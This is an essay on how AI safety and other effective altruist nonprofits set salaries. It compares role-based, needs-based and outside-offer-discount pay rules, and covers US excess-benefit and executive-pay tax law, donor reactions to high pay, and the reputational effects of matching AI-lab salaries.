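Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, chose a simpler formula. Seniority determined at least 90% of pay, and years at the organisation determined the rest. The formula ignored personal need, partly because the charity's leaders thought that, beyond basics such as food and shelter, nobody could clearly separate needs from wants. They also feared that if pay depended on need, staff would have to negotiate over their expenses, which could favour men and native English speakers. Staff could accept less than the formula set and return to full pay at any time.

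Animal Charity Evaluators also paid every type of work equally. An AI safety group that did this would have to pay everyone as much as a machine learning engineer or struggle to hire engineers. Giving What We Can avoids this problem by adding a bonus for a few jobs, such as software engineering, that have very high salaries at companies.

Setting pay by role still requires a benchmark, and funders can choose a higher one than the groups they fund. In the discussion of *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, a Coefficient employee said the organisation compares its pay with other foundations and with jobs of similar responsibility. A former chief economist at the research group IDinsight saw a steady flow of talented staff leave for funders, which can pay more. High pay may also keep people in jobs where they do less good than they could elsewhere. To reduce this risk, Coefficient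 now offers a modest severance payment to staff who leave voluntarily.

### Paying people what they need

Joey Savoie's 2017 policy was much more austere. He and his wife decided to live on about $10,000 a year each, close to the world's average GDP per person, because that is what everyone would get if incomes were equal. He budgeted $220 a month for rent and $170 for food. The couple shared a room in a basement flat with another tenant. He acknowledged that it helped to have no student debt and to live in Canada, where he had no healthcare costs.

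Savoie chose that income only for himself, but the charity he co-founded, now called AIM, also became known for low pay. AIM helps people start charities, mostly to fight poverty and improve animal welfare. Until 2026 its full-time staff earned about £42,000 to £55,000. In an April 2026 survey, 47% said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less than they wanted. AIM has only a little over 20 staff, so these percentages describe few people.

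AIM responded by widening its London range to £40,000–£90,000. Staff work out a private budget and ask for one figure, and managers do not question how they live. The average salary rose by about £10,000, and requests were well below the maximum, although people outside the organisation had warned that everyone would ask for it.

This is encouraging, but AIM tested its policy on people who had already accepted much lower pay. AIM expects new recruits to use more of the range. An AI safety group that let engineers choose any salary up to what a lab would pay would take a much bigger risk.

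### Two people in the same job

Suppose Grace and Hugo do the same research job equally well. Grace could earn $450,000 elsewhere and Hugo $120,000. Grace lives alone, while Hugo supports two children. In the table, the standard salary for the role is $150,000, and under a needs-based rule Grace would ask for $80,000 and Hugo for $110,000.

| Rule | Grace's pay | Grace gives up | Hugo's pay | Hugo gives up |
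|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below the outside option | $315,000 | $135,000 | $84,000 | $36,000 |
| Standard salary for the role | $150,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | Nothing: he gains $30,000 |
| What each person needs | $80,000 | $370,000 | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| World average income, as in 2017 | $10,000 | $440,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |

Under the discount rule, Grace earns almost four times as much as Hugo for equal work. Its best defence is that both give up the same share of their income. Economists often assume that a given percentage change in income matters about equally to rich and poor people. If so, a 30% cut is an equal sacrifice for both. Under the role rule, Grace gives up two-thirds of her potential income, while Hugo ends up richer.

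But what people could earn elsewhere depends partly on luck and on other employers' prejudices. If companies would pay a man $200,000 and an equally good woman $180,000, a nonprofit that takes 30% off each will pay them $140,000 and $126,000, copying the companies' unfairness without intending to. Hugo also has good reason to resent earning $84,000 beside a colleague on $315,000, however much she gave up.

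Equal pay can be expensive, though. If Grace won't work for less than $315,000, paying both of them that much costs $630,000, compared with $399,000 under the discount rule. *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* describes two charities that tried to recruit people from GiveWell and the Gates Foundation. Neither felt able to match one candidate's salary, because the newcomer would have earned more than their manager and many other salaries would have had to rise too. The next-best candidates were good enough that the charities didn't think raising pay was worth the cost.

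Paying more for a hard-to-fill job is easier to defend than paying more for a particular person, since Hugo would also get the higher salary if he could do that job. One reader of the Giving What We Can policy argued that no charity employee should earn more than private employers pay for comparable work, because the charity would then be serving its own staff. Hugo's $150,000 could be within that limit even though he could not get it from a company.

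### Checking what someone could earn

A discount rule also requires a believable estimate of what each person could earn elsewhere. Lightcone has used previous salaries, job offers and estimates by independent people with industry experience. When a reader asked in 2021 how it would treat senior engineers who could earn $450,000, Habryka said he had not yet settled on a method but expected to ask a third party for an estimate or discuss candidates' evidence with them.

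The reader saw two problems with asking for offer letters. Candidates might look at their other options and change their minds, or they might never apply if they had to interview at companies where they didn't want to work. Habryka was happy to take the first risk. He had told people to explore other jobs seriously even after he made them an offer, so that both sides could be confident about the choice.

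His approach is sensible for a small team that wants people to stay, since someone who leaves after seeing one good offer might have left within a year anyway. It is less attractive to a group like METR, which has few suitable candidates and could lose one to a job the candidate would otherwise never have considered.

Basing pay on offer letters also rewards people for collecting offers. Under Lightcone's rule, a candidate who can demonstrate an extra $50,000 in outside pay gets an extra $35,000 a year in salary. A less confident candidate, or one too busy to attend interviews, would get less for the same work. Third-party estimates reduce this problem, but an estimator has to decide which employers count. If Lightcone used the average Anthropic package of $1.28 million, a 30% discount would still leave a salary of nearly $900,000. Lightcone helps to avoid this by insisting on a conservative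 estimate and a similar job.

Basing pay on a candidate's old salary can raise legal problems. Jeff Kaufman counted 15 US states, including California, that ban private employers from asking about it. Candidates in California may still volunteer the figure, but a pay rule that relies on this will treat people differently according to how much they reveal.

### Is a low default a nudge or a trick?

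A reader objected that staff on market salaries would give back less than they now forgo, because people stick with defaults. Hartmann replied that this implied charities were tricking people into giving up more than they consciously would. He later said he had written this reply too quickly, and praised the reader's comparison with organ donation.

The comparison works only if staff can get the higher salary. If a job's salary is fixed at $150,000, candidates can only accept or decline, so there is no default to change. Suppose instead that a nonprofit is willing to pay each of its 20 staff $200,000. If it pays them $150,000 unless they ask for more, and five ask, it saves $750,000. If it pays them $200,000 unless they volunteer to take $50,000 less, and four volunteer, it saves $200,000. The $550,000 difference comes from 11 people who would keep whichever salary was the default.

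For those 11, the low default is a nudge rather than a trick as long as they know they can get the full salary by sending a short message, and the nonprofit isn't relying on them being too embarrassed to ask. A right to ask for more does little to help staff who are uncomfortable using it. Before 2026, AIM aimed to pay according to need, but its staff generally felt uncomfortable asking for what they needed, and its survey found a subtle culture of shame about money.

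The small staff donations in 80,000 Hours' donor list fit the reader's prediction that optional salary sacrifice raises less money. They are weak evidence, because staff had already accepted pay set by nonprofit standards and may also have donated elsewhere.

A nonprofit could avoid the problem by having no default. Its offer letter could state the full salary and ask the candidate to write in the amount they want, up to that figure. Only the person who runs payroll would need to know the answer, and staff could choose again every year. The nonprofit would probably save less than with a low default, but it could honestly describe the savings as gifts.

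### Passion and pressure

Another reader of Hartmann's post thought charities should take advantage of whatever makes people willing to work for less. He imagined someone who would accept half the usual charity salary because they believe that only a job at the Against Malaria Foundation will get them into heaven. He thought the foundation should pay them half so that it could save more people, unless the employee would suffer too much.

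This goes too far, because the foundation would be profiting from a belief it has no reason to think is true. An AI safety nonprofit would do something similar if it let a researcher believe that taking a pay cut would fund a colleague, when its main funder would instead reduce its grant. The argument from beneficiaries is also weaker where funders already have money waiting to be spent.

Employers may not notice when they take advantage of their staff's enthusiasm. Jae Yun Kim and colleagues reported in 2020 that people find poor treatment, such as unpaid overtime or demeaning tasks outside the job description, more acceptable when they think the worker is passionate about the job. Participants tended to assume that a passionate worker would have volunteered anyway, or that the work was its own reward. A nonprofit director could easily reason the same way about a researcher who fears a catastrophe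 from AI.

Animal Charity Evaluators surveyed animal and effective altruist charities in December 2018, and 20 replied, mostly through their directors. Three-quarters thought their staff were satisfied with their pay, yet 65% thought staff should earn more, and all of those blamed a lack of money. Animal Charity Evaluators suspected that some leaders assume staff expect to make sacrifices. The directors were guessing at other people's satisfaction, and AIM's survey shows how much staff may keep to themselves.

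Colleagues and donors can add to the pressure. Kaufman worried that funders might start to treat voluntary pay cuts as a sign that staff believe in an organisation. Managers would then have a reason to push for cuts, and the cuts would reflect the workplace more than the beliefs of its staff. One donor in the Hartmann discussion did find low pay reassuring, but recognised that such information could never be truly private in a small charity. If a charity with three employees publishes the total they gave up, each can make a good guess at how much the other two gave up.

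Pay transparency can protect staff from favouritism, but it can also reveal their voluntary pay cuts. One of Kaufman's readers feared that, under Massachusetts law, an employer might use one person's cut to justify lower pay for others with the same title. The employer might also have to quote a lower minimum to new applicants. Kaufman replied that the law covers only employers with at least 25 staff in the state, and that he would expect pay ranges to be only somewhat wider.

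Wide pay ranges are a bigger problem for discount rules. California requires employers with 15 or more staff to state a pay range in job advertisements. If Grace and Hugo's employer advertised their job honestly, it would have to state a range of roughly $84,000 to $315,000, from which an applicant would learn very little. Under a role rule, it could state a single salary.

In Animal Charity Evaluators' survey of charities, 58% of respondents favoured letting staff see each other's pay, but only about a third of the charities allowed it. Animal Charity Evaluators shared its own pay formula with staff but kept individual salaries private, partly because a future employer might use a low salary to justify a low offer.

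### Who can't afford the job?

Low pay excludes people with children, debts or relatives to support, which is partly why it is a flawed test of commitment. AIM lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a salary difference of roughly £5,000 a year. It also heard that some founders of charities it had helped to start, who had based their own pay on AIM's, were under serious financial strain.

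One of Hartmann's critics doubted that exclusion was a big problem, because most effective altruist organisations pay enough to put staff in the top few per cent of earners worldwide. That is a good reply to anyone who calls these salaries poverty pay, but it doesn't help a parent in London whose rent and childcare cost more than the job pays after tax.

Another critic argued that a charity should ask whether widening access is the best use of its donors' money. For an AI safety nonprofit with unfilled posts, widening access often will be the best use, because the excluded candidates include people it needs. There is a little evidence against this from one charity, which told Animal Charity Evaluators that applicants for its paid and unpaid internships were equally skilled. But a small charity can fill a few internships without reaching everyone who would be good at them, while a nonprofit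 looking for an experienced security engineer may have only three serious candidates.

A nonprofit can meet some of these needs without asking people to justify their salaries. 80,000 Hours pays by role but gives parents a childcare allowance for children under five and up to 14 weeks of fully paid parental leave. This kind of help could determine whether Hugo takes the job, and Grace would have no reason to think he earned more for the same work.

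## Law, donors and reputation as limits on nonprofit pay

Whatever rule a nonprofit uses to set pay, it may have to defend the result to the tax authorities, its donors or the press.

### What US law counts as too much

US charities may pay high salaries, but not more than the work is worth. The IRS's *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a manual for its examiners, defines reasonable pay as what similar organisations, whether charities or companies, would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. Pay here includes bonuses, severance and most benefits.

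Pay above that level is an "excess benefit" if it goes to someone who has had substantial influence over the charity in the past five years. Voting board members, chief executives and finance chiefs always count as influential, and the rule covers their close relatives too. A founder or the head of a large department may also count, depending on the circumstances, but a researcher who has no management role usually doesn't.

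The tax penalties fall on individuals, not the charity. Suppose a director receives $700,000 when $500,000 would have been reasonable. She owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $50,000, and must also repay the $200,000 with interest. If she fails to repay in time, she owes another 200%, or $400,000. Board members who knowingly approved the salary owe 10% of the excess between them, up to a limit of $20,000. In serious cases the IRS can also revoke the charity's tax exemption.

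These taxes mostly don't apply to ordinary staff, but the law still limits what a charity can pay them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains that a charity may give private benefits to outsiders and junior employees only if those benefits are incidental to its public purpose. The report adds that a charity must usually show broad public support to avoid being classed as a private foundation, which may be hard for a group funded by one family. Private foundations face a different tax on excessive pay, which starts at 10%.

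### Can a board use lab salaries as a benchmark?

A board can protect itself by following a procedure. Members with no conflict of interest must approve the pay in advance, relying on suitable data about comparable jobs. They must also record the decision and the data behind it within 60 days or by their next meeting, whichever is later. The IRS must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it has strong enough evidence against the board's data. A board that skips the procedure loses this presumption, but the IRS can't treat the omission as evidence of overpayment.

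Suitable data can include independent salary surveys, pay for equivalent jobs at companies, and written job offers to the same person from similar institutions. A charity with annual income below $1 million needs figures from only three comparable organisations.

Nonprofits can therefore legally compare their pay with that of for-profit companies, but the employers have to be similar. In one of the manual's examples, a man used published surveys to justify a salary of $100,000. A lawyer later told him that part of his pay was an excess benefit, because the surveyed organisations were much larger than his and he worked only three-quarters of full-time hours. By the same reasoning, the Anthropic chief executive's pay is a poor benchmark for the head of a nonprofit with 35 staff.

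The comparison is better for an engineer who would do nearly the same work at either place. A written offer from a lab would be useful evidence, though an examiner might still question whether a company with 5,300 employees is a similar institution. A careful board would add salary figures from smaller AI companies and other nonprofits, and record why it chose a salary near the top of the range.

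Fixed pay in a newcomer's first written contract is exempt from the excess benefit taxes if the person had no influence over the charity before signing. But if the charity can end the contract without a substantial penalty, the contract counts as a new one from the earliest date the charity could do so. Since most American employers can dismiss staff at any time, the exemption probably protects few directors for long.

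### The tax on pay above $1 million

In 2017, Congress created a separate 21% tax on the part of an employee's pay above $1 million. The charity pays it, even if the salary is reasonable. On a package of $1.5 million, the tax is 21% of $500,000, or $105,000, so the employee costs at least $1.605 million.

Until recently the tax covered only a charity's five best-paid employees and anyone who had been in that group at any time since 2017. The IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026) confirms that it covers every employee for tax years beginning after December 31, 2025. The IRS plans exceptions for some people who work mainly for a related organisation and only limited hours for the charity.

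The table shows the effect on a nonprofit with ten equally paid researchers, none of whom were covered by the tax in earlier years. The figures apply if the whole package counts as pay for tax purposes.

| Pay per researcher | Tax on each covered researcher | Total under the old rule | Total under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $580,000 | None | None | None |
| $1.28 million | $58,800 | $294,000 | $588,000 |
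| $1.5 million | $105,000 | $525,000 | $1.05 million |

The first row is roughly the highest salary that METR advertised in 2026, so the tax is irrelevant even to one of the best-paying groups in the field. The second row is the average Anthropic package. A nonprofit that raised ten researchers from $300,000 to that level would spend $9.8 million more on pay, and the tax would add at most 6% to that increase. Almost any funder willing to pay the $9.8 million would pay the tax too. A charity cannot avoid the tax by having a related company pay part of an employee's salary, because the two amounts are added together.

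Lees (2025) reports in *Charity Commission will take action if 'line is crossed' by executives* that trustees in England and Wales have a legal duty to be prudent about pay, and that the head of the Charity Commission, the regulator, promised to act against those who cross the line. The regulator did not specify what it would do. The accounting rules in the Charities SORP also require charities to publish how many staff earn more than £60,000, in bands of £10,000, so a researcher on £95,000 would appear in the accounts unnamed.

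### Do donors punish high pay?

Nonprofit directors often worry that donors will give less if they learn that staff earn a lot. The best-known experiment on a related question is about overhead, the money a charity spends on administration and fundraising. Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy, who published it in 2014, worked with an educational charity to send fundraising letters to 40,000 people, according to KPBS. Some letters only asked for money. The others mentioned $10,000 that the charity already had, and described it as seed funding, as a fund to match new gifts, or as money that would cover overhead so that every new dollar went to the programme.

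The overhead letter raised almost three times as much as the plain request, according to HuffPost. It also raised 75% more than the letter about seed funding and 90% more than the one about matching. The sum was the same in the overhead, seed funding and matching letters, so donors were responding to what they thought their own money would buy. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, one of the researchers admits to caring about overhead as well as impact, despite knowing that only impact should matter.

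Charles, Sloan and Schubert, in *If Someone Else Pays for Overhead, Do Donors Still Care?*, ran an online experiment with people who were not students and also found that donations fell as overhead rose. (This is Peter Schubert, not the Stefan Schubert who argued for higher pay.)

These experiments are good evidence that donors dislike overhead but weak evidence about salaries. At an AI safety nonprofit, a researcher's salary is most of what the programme costs, so a donor who objects to overhead might be happy to pay for it. Donors are more likely to object to an operations manager's salary. A nonprofit could copy the successful letter by asking a large funder to cover administration, so that small donors can pay for research. Its total spending would stay the same, so the appeal would work partly because donors overlook that money given for one purpose frees up money for another.

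In *The Impact of CEO Compensation on Nonprofit Donations*, Balsam and Harris (2014) found that donations fell after charities disclosed high executive pay. Large, sophisticated donors seemed to look up the figures in Form 990, the public tax return, while smaller donors reacted to news reports. For this line of research, Harris and five helpers reviewed more than 900 articles about nonprofits, according to Rutgers University.

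Colleges provide similar evidence. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* publishes an annual list of the ten best-paid presidents of private US colleges. The colleges on the list received up to $5 million less in donations in the following financial year than similar colleges, despite putting more effort into fundraising. *The Problem of Nonprofit Executive Pay?*, which followed US colleges and universities over nine years, likewise found that excessive executive pay reduced donations. It also found that presidents earned less where donations made up a larger share of the college's income, as one would expect if boards fear angering donors.

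None of these researchers could assign salaries at random. A charity that overpays its chief executive may be badly run in other ways, and donors may be reacting to that. Comparing colleges on the list with similar colleges that were not on it reduces this problem, because the difference between them is publicity.

Fleischman (2021) found, in up to 44,807 observations from US tax returns, that donors and grantmakers gave less when a chief executive's pay was high relative to peers', but did not react to high pay as such. A $300,000 salary could therefore reduce donations to a group whose peers pay $150,000 but not to one whose peers pay $290,000. The result leaves open which peers donors have in mind. METR's salaries will seem modest to a donor who compares it with Anthropic, but not to one who compares it with a food bank.

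Donors may not know what normal pay is. In an experiment in *The Effects of Nonprofit Pay and Market Pay Transparency on Donor Trust*, donors trusted well-paid and poorly paid managers equally when they had little information about market pay. A nonprofit that pays less than the market therefore gets more credit for it if it publishes the market rate.

### A donor who prefers unpaid managers

Some donors react to pay even without a benchmark. One forum commenter trusted Marcus Abramovitch more because he manages a charitable fund without a salary. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, paid its chief operating officer $227,461, which the commenter could understand intellectually but did not find inspiring. Managers of the marine conservation group Sea Shepherd Global had inspired the commenter by sleeping on volunteers' couches during an official trip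 to save the price of a hotel.

Abramovitch replied that he was not poor, as his investments had done well and he had job offers to fall back on. The commenter had already assumed this, and admired him because people who had earned much more had given less.

Donors who cannot inspect charities can sensibly trust those with unpaid managers, but any test based on low pay favours people who are already well off. A hotel room also costs little compared with the benefit of having a rested negotiator.

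### Funders who can check the work

Most of the money in AI safety comes from funders who don't need to rely on such clues. A grantmaker can read a nonprofit's research, question its director and see the salary budget before approving a grant. A grantmaker who thinks the salaries are too high can discuss them with the nonprofit, whereas a small donor who reads about them in the news may stop giving.

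Suppose a nonprofit gets $8 million a year from one large funder and $400,000 from hundreds of small donors. If a pay rise reduces small donations by 30%, the nonprofit loses $120,000, or 1.4% of its income. If the large funder cuts its grant by 10%, the nonprofit loses $800,000. A director considering a raise therefore has far more reason to worry about the large funder's reaction than about the small donors'.

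Large funders may care about pay, since Balsam and Harris found that sophisticated donors look for the figures and react to them. But most donors in their study were supporting ordinary charities, which rarely lose staff to companies that pay over a million dollars. *Considerations on Compensation* gives its writer's impression that most funders of work on the long-term future would accept market salaries and that some might even prefer them, though the writer thought someone should test this. METR is one encouraging case, since it pays market salaries and can still raise the money it needs.

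Newer donors are harder to predict. Many of them will be Anthropic employees, who are unlikely to find a $300,000 salary shocking. They may still expect nonprofit staff to sacrifice some pay, particularly if they see their own work at the lab as a way of funding other people's work. A nonprofit that hopes for their support could ask a few of them for their views before it changes its pay policy.

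Small donors also make a group less dependent on a single funder. A campaign group that needs members should give members' views on pay more weight than a technical research group does.

### How high pay looks to everyone else

In a popular 2022 post, George Rosenfeld warned effective altruists that spending freely could damage their reputation. He was concerned about much more than salaries. The movement was known for urging people to give carefully because a modest donation can save a life, so lavish spending on its own members could look hypocritical.

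The charge of hypocrisy is stronger against an AI safety nonprofit whose leaders talk about sacrifice, or whose donors live modestly in order to give, than against one that has never asked anyone to live frugally.

Reputation is a reason to pay less only if people outside the organisation notice the salaries, disapprove of them and then act in a way that harms its work. A voter's complaint about pay does little harm, but a senator who cites high salaries to dismiss a policy group's evidence on an AI bill could undo a year of work. Any such loss has to be weighed against the recruitment gains that Stefan Schubert expected from higher pay, and it will usually be larger for groups that advise governments than for those that publish technical papers.

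*Considerations on Compensation* argues that a headline about a local nonprofit paying its engineers $500,000 would look bad, but that a typical reader would think much the same of one paying $300,000. If so, a nonprofit that already pays $300,000 would do little further harm to its reputation by paying more.

The reply is convincing about those two figures, but it can't justify every raise. A nonprofit that pays $130,000 is unlikely to be in the news for its salaries, but one that moves to $300,000 could be. A further rise to $1 million could still be harmful, even if each step on the way seemed small. The argument is most useful to groups that already pay well by ordinary standards and are deciding whether to match a lab's cash salaries.

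The essay also called the risk of deterring future donors and employees insignificant if artificial general intelligence was less than 30 years away. That is reasonable for supporters who might take a decade to win over. It doesn't apply to a policy group whose credibility matters for a vote next month, and short timelines make that vote more important.

In 2026, a Chinese news site retold Business Insider's visit to METR under a headline saying that the field could not find people even at $500,000 a year. The headline presented this as a shortage of talent rather than a scandal. This one business story shows that a nonprofit can make such a salary understandable by explaining whom it is competing with for staff, though it can't show how a hostile journalist would treat the same figure.

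Some prominent attacks on AI safety groups have been about who funds them. In 2023, critics objected to Open Philanthropy helping to pay the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, seeking information about their funding. Lower salaries would not have answered either complaint, though they might give critics one less argument, since billionaire funding looks worse when the person it supports earns $500,000.

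Much of the evidence on donors concerns chief executives, whose pay is also the easiest for journalists to criticize. An AI safety nonprofit could therefore match AI labs' cash salaries for a few technical jobs that are hard to fill while keeping its director's pay moderate, if it can still hire a good director. Form 990 would reveal some of the engineers' salaries, so the nonprofit might as well publish its pay ranges first, along with the company salaries its board used as benchmarks.
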